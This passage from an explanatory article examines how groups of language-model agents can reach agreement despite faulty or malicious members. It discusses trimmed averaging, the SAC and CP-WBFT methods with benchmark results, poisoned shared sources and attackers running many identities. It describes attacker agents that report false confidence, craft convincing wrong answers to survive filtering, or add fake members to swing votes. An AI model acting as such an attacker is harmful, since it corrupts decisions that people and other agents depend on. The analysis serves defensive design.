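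The bad answer was also easy to spot, since the researchers had inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random. The honest evaluators were worse at detecting plausible mistakes. They ranked one wrong answer from an honest worker fourth, with 83.0 points against 88.2 for the winner, and ranked one of the right answers sixth. An attacker who submitted a plausible wrong answer would have started much closer to first place.

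### Discarding extreme numbers

Some rules need no separate panel, because each agent filters what it receives. In the simplest case, the agents exchange numbers. Suppose an agent holds 12 and receives 10, 11, 13 and 50 from its neighbours. It expects at most one of them to be faulty, so it drops the highest and lowest numbers and averages the rest:

(11 + 12 + 13) / 3 = 12

A plain average of all five numbers would be 19.2, so one bad value would have moved the agent by more than seven.

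The agent can drop 50 without knowing that it is false. It also dropped 10, which may have been honest, but this matters little because other honest numbers remain nearby. If an attacker that knows about the filter sends 12.9 instead of 50, the agent drops 10 and 13 and gets an average of about 11.97. The average now includes the attacker's number, but that number lies between two honest ones and can do little harm.

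If at most one neighbour is faulty, the result stays within the range of the honest numbers. Two attackers can break this guarantee. If two neighbours send 50 and the others send 10 and 11, the agent drops 10 and one of the 50s, and its average rises to 24.3. To tolerate f faulty neighbours, the agent has to drop f numbers at each end, so it needs more than 2f neighbours to have any of their numbers left.

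### What replaces the number line

Text answers have no natural order. "Use library A" is neither higher nor lower than "use library B", so an agent can't drop the extremes until it has some way to rank the answers. Lee and colleagues have each agent rank them with its own model. Their method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), works like this:

1. Each agent writes an answer and scores it between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be correct.
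2. It sends the answer to its neighbours and keeps the score to itself.
3. It scores every answer it receives.
4. It looks at the answers that score below its own and drops up to f of the worst.
5. It writes a new answer after reading its old one and the ones it kept.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat for six rounds. Suppose f is three and an agent scores its own answer 0.7. If the answers it receives score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, it drops the three lowest. Unlike the rule for numbers, SAC removes answers only from the low end, because a high score is supposed to indicate a good answer.

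This weakens the guarantee. With numbers, any value that survives lies between honest values, whereas an answer that survives SAC only has to score at least as well as the worst answer from a reliable agent, according to the agent doing the scoring. A polished wrong answer may score 0.95 and survive every round. Lee and colleagues' claim that an attacker can't manipulate how others evaluate its answers is true of the reported confidence, but the attacker still writes the text that the other agents judge, and confident arguments have persuaded agents in debates.

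The table shows how often most of the honest agents reached the right answer in groups of seven agents that could all message each other. Each group had four strong agents. The first four tests also had two weaker honest agents and one attacker, and the last had three attackers instead. The attackers repeated answers from weak models and reported a confidence of 1.0 to CP-WBFT.

| Questions | Strong model | One strong agent alone | CP-WBFT | SAC |
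|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (100 problems) | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 49.0% | 78.0% |
| Commonsense170k (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 83–85% | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 47.2% | 74.6% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74–78% | 0% | 76.7% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 10.0% | 93.3% |

SAC is clearly better than CP-WBFT against this attacker, but it mostly preserves what a single strong agent could already do. It also takes a lot of compute, as seven agents need 91 model calls over six rounds to answer one question.

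In the last row, all four strong agents started with the right answer to every question, so a plain vote on the first answers would have been right every time, by four votes to three. SAC was right 93.3 per cent of the time. Lee and colleagues don't report a plain vote in any of their tests, so it's unclear how much of SAC's protection comes from its filter and how much from the four strong agents' majority.

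In a smaller test on 30 mathematics problems, extra attackers replaced the weaker honest agents. SAC's results in a fully connected group were 86.7 per cent with one attacker, 83.3 with two and 93.3 with three. This doesn't show that extra attackers are harmless, because they gave the same sort of answers as the weaker agents they replaced and didn't tailor their arguments to get a high score.

SAC also needs a well-connected network, because an agent that drops all its neighbours gets no information from the group. Lee and colleagues use a condition called (f + 1)-robustness, which means that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with at least f + 1 neighbours outside its own group. This ensures that information can still spread after every agent has dropped f neighbours.

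However, the condition doesn't determine which neighbours each agent keeps. In a fully connected group of seven with three bad members, each reliable agent has three reliable neighbours and three bad ones. If the bad answers are convincing enough, a reliable agent could drop the three reliable neighbours and keep the three bad ones. Lee and colleagues recognise a related problem, in which an overconfident agent gives low scores to correct answers and stays wrong despite having reliable neighbours.

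### Does randomness rule out the classical protocols?

Chu argues that classical fault tolerance can't work for language models because it assumes that agents behave deterministically and verifiably. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, and nobody can fully inspect its reasoning. Chu adds that the number of compromised agents can grow while the system runs.

A common way to make a computer system reliable is to run the same program on several machines and take a majority vote on the results. Lamport and colleagues note that this depends on all the working machines producing the same output from the same input. Five honest agents that each write the currency feature will produce five different programs, so none will have a majority even though nothing has gone wrong.

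But the generals' problem doesn't require loyal generals to think alike. Each general can form an opinion in any way, including by tossing a coin. The protocol starts once there is an opinion to send, and all it has to do is deliver the same one to everybody. A group of agents can use it in the same way:

1. One agent writes a program, with all the randomness that involves.
2. The agent's software saves the exact text and signs it.
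3. The agents' software passes copies around, as the lieutenants do with a signed order.
4. Every honest agent ends up with the same text, or with the same fallback if the sender cheated.

After the first step, the program is a fixed string of characters, and the protocol treats it like any other file. The agents' reasoning can stay hidden because the protocol allows for a faulty member doing anything, for any reason. However, ordinary software has to run the protocol, because a language model told to follow the steps might skip one.

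Chu credits Jo and Park with a proof that language-model agents with random outputs need verification methods that no classical protocol provides. If Chu means *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, that paper contains no such proof. It describes and tests DecentLLMs, which uses signatures and a standard broadcast protocol to ensure that honest evaluators have the same answers and scores, so it is an example of classical methods working alongside models with random outputs.

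Chu's point that the number of faulty agents can grow is stronger. A protocol designed for two faulty agents guarantees nothing once there are three, and a message that spreads like CORBA could take the group past its limit in a few turns. Still, this is a reason to doubt that the number of faulty agents will stay below the limit, and it would apply equally to a computer virus spreading among ordinary machines.

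The protocols don't guarantee that the agreed answer is correct. Lamport and colleagues say that the loyal generals should also avoid a bad plan, but they don't define what makes a plan bad. They argue that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly split, in which case neither choice could count as bad. This reasoning makes sense if the generals' opinions are the best guide available, but it doesn't hold for questions such as whether a library has a security flaw, where one answer is wrong however many honest agents believe it.

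Lee and colleagues deal with this by treating an honest agent as faulty when it gives a wrong answer. Honest errors then quickly use up the number of faults a group can tolerate. A group of seven can tolerate two faulty members under the classical bound. If each agent is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, three or more are wrong on about 15 per cent of questions, even with no attacker. If one of the seven is an attacker who is always wrong, this rises to about 34 per cent.

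### When nobody is faulty and everyone is wrong

All these rules work only when few members are faulty, so they offer no protection when a poisoned document misleads the whole group. Every agent still follows the protocol, so none counts as faulty, and the protocol leads them to agree on the error.

Suppose the shop expands its panel to four reviewers who exchange signed votes, which is more than enough to tolerate one traitor. The notebook lists a flawed library as safe, and all four reviewers believe it. They approve the code, and their matching signatures give the shop genuine, tamper-proof evidence that they agreed. That evidence may make people less likely to check the library again.

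Some of the rules would do harm if one reviewer had found the truth:

- Under CP-WBFT, a reviewer who has found a conflicting report may be less sure than colleagues who have seen only the notebook, and would then adopt their answer.
- Under SAC, the other reviewers may give the dissenting answer their lowest score and drop it.
- In the number example, if 10, 11, 12 and 13 all came from one corrupted source and 50 was the true figure, the agent would still drop 50.

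A panel of evaluators has the same weakness if it checks the answers against the same notebook.

Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the Byzantine generals problem can only ensure that every processor uses the same values. For important inputs, they advise using several separate devices, such as several radars in a missile defence system. The processors still need a protocol to agree on what each radar reported.

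In the shop, the independent security database could serve as the second radar. The reviewers would first agree on what the notebook and the database each contain, then apply a rule to any conflict. A majority vote can't settle a conflict between two sources, so a sensible rule would be to hold the release until someone has explained the difference.

### One operator with many identities

A limit on faulty members also gives little protection if an attacker can add members. Suppose seven honest agents from different companies vote on which tools to trust, using private, unsigned messages. An attacker who joins under three names brings the group to ten, the minimum needed to tolerate three faulty members. With a fourth name, the group has 11 members but would need 13 to tolerate four faulty ones. With signed messages, an attacker would need seven names to tie a majority vote.

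Signatures don't solve this, because a signature proves which key signed a message, and one operator can create thousands of keys. The operator could also make the false members look unrelated by giving each one slightly different instructions or a slightly different model.

The usual answer is to check agents' identities before giving them votes. But agents in an open network can't assume that they share an identity provider, as Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*. Their paper surveys two tools that could help. A decentralised identifier is a name that an agent can prove it controls without relying on a central registry. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the agent from someone else, such as a certificate that a particular company owns it.

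An attacker can create as many identifiers as it likes, so the credential and the voting rule together have to limit how many votes it gets. For example, the group could accept only agents with a certificate from a business register and allow one vote per company. An attacker would then have to set up four companies to get four votes. This is still possible, and the rule excludes honest individuals who have no company.

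One vote per owner would also leave the shop's own two reviewers with a single vote between them, because they have the same owner. It would be better to keep both votes and count all the agents from each outside company as one member. The shop should check who controls an agent as well as who built it, because two marketplace sellers could be reselling the same operator's service.

Another option in the survey is staking, in which each member puts down a deposit that it can lose for misbehaving. If the deposit is £500, an attacker needs £2,000 to run four identities. This would deter someone who wants to cause trouble but not someone who stands to gain £10,000 from getting flawed code approved. The group also needs a way to decide who has misbehaved. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can secretly alter, can't determine whether an agent's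 reasoning is correct. If the group takes deposits from members who voted against the majority, a lone reviewer who spots a real flaw would lose money for reporting it.
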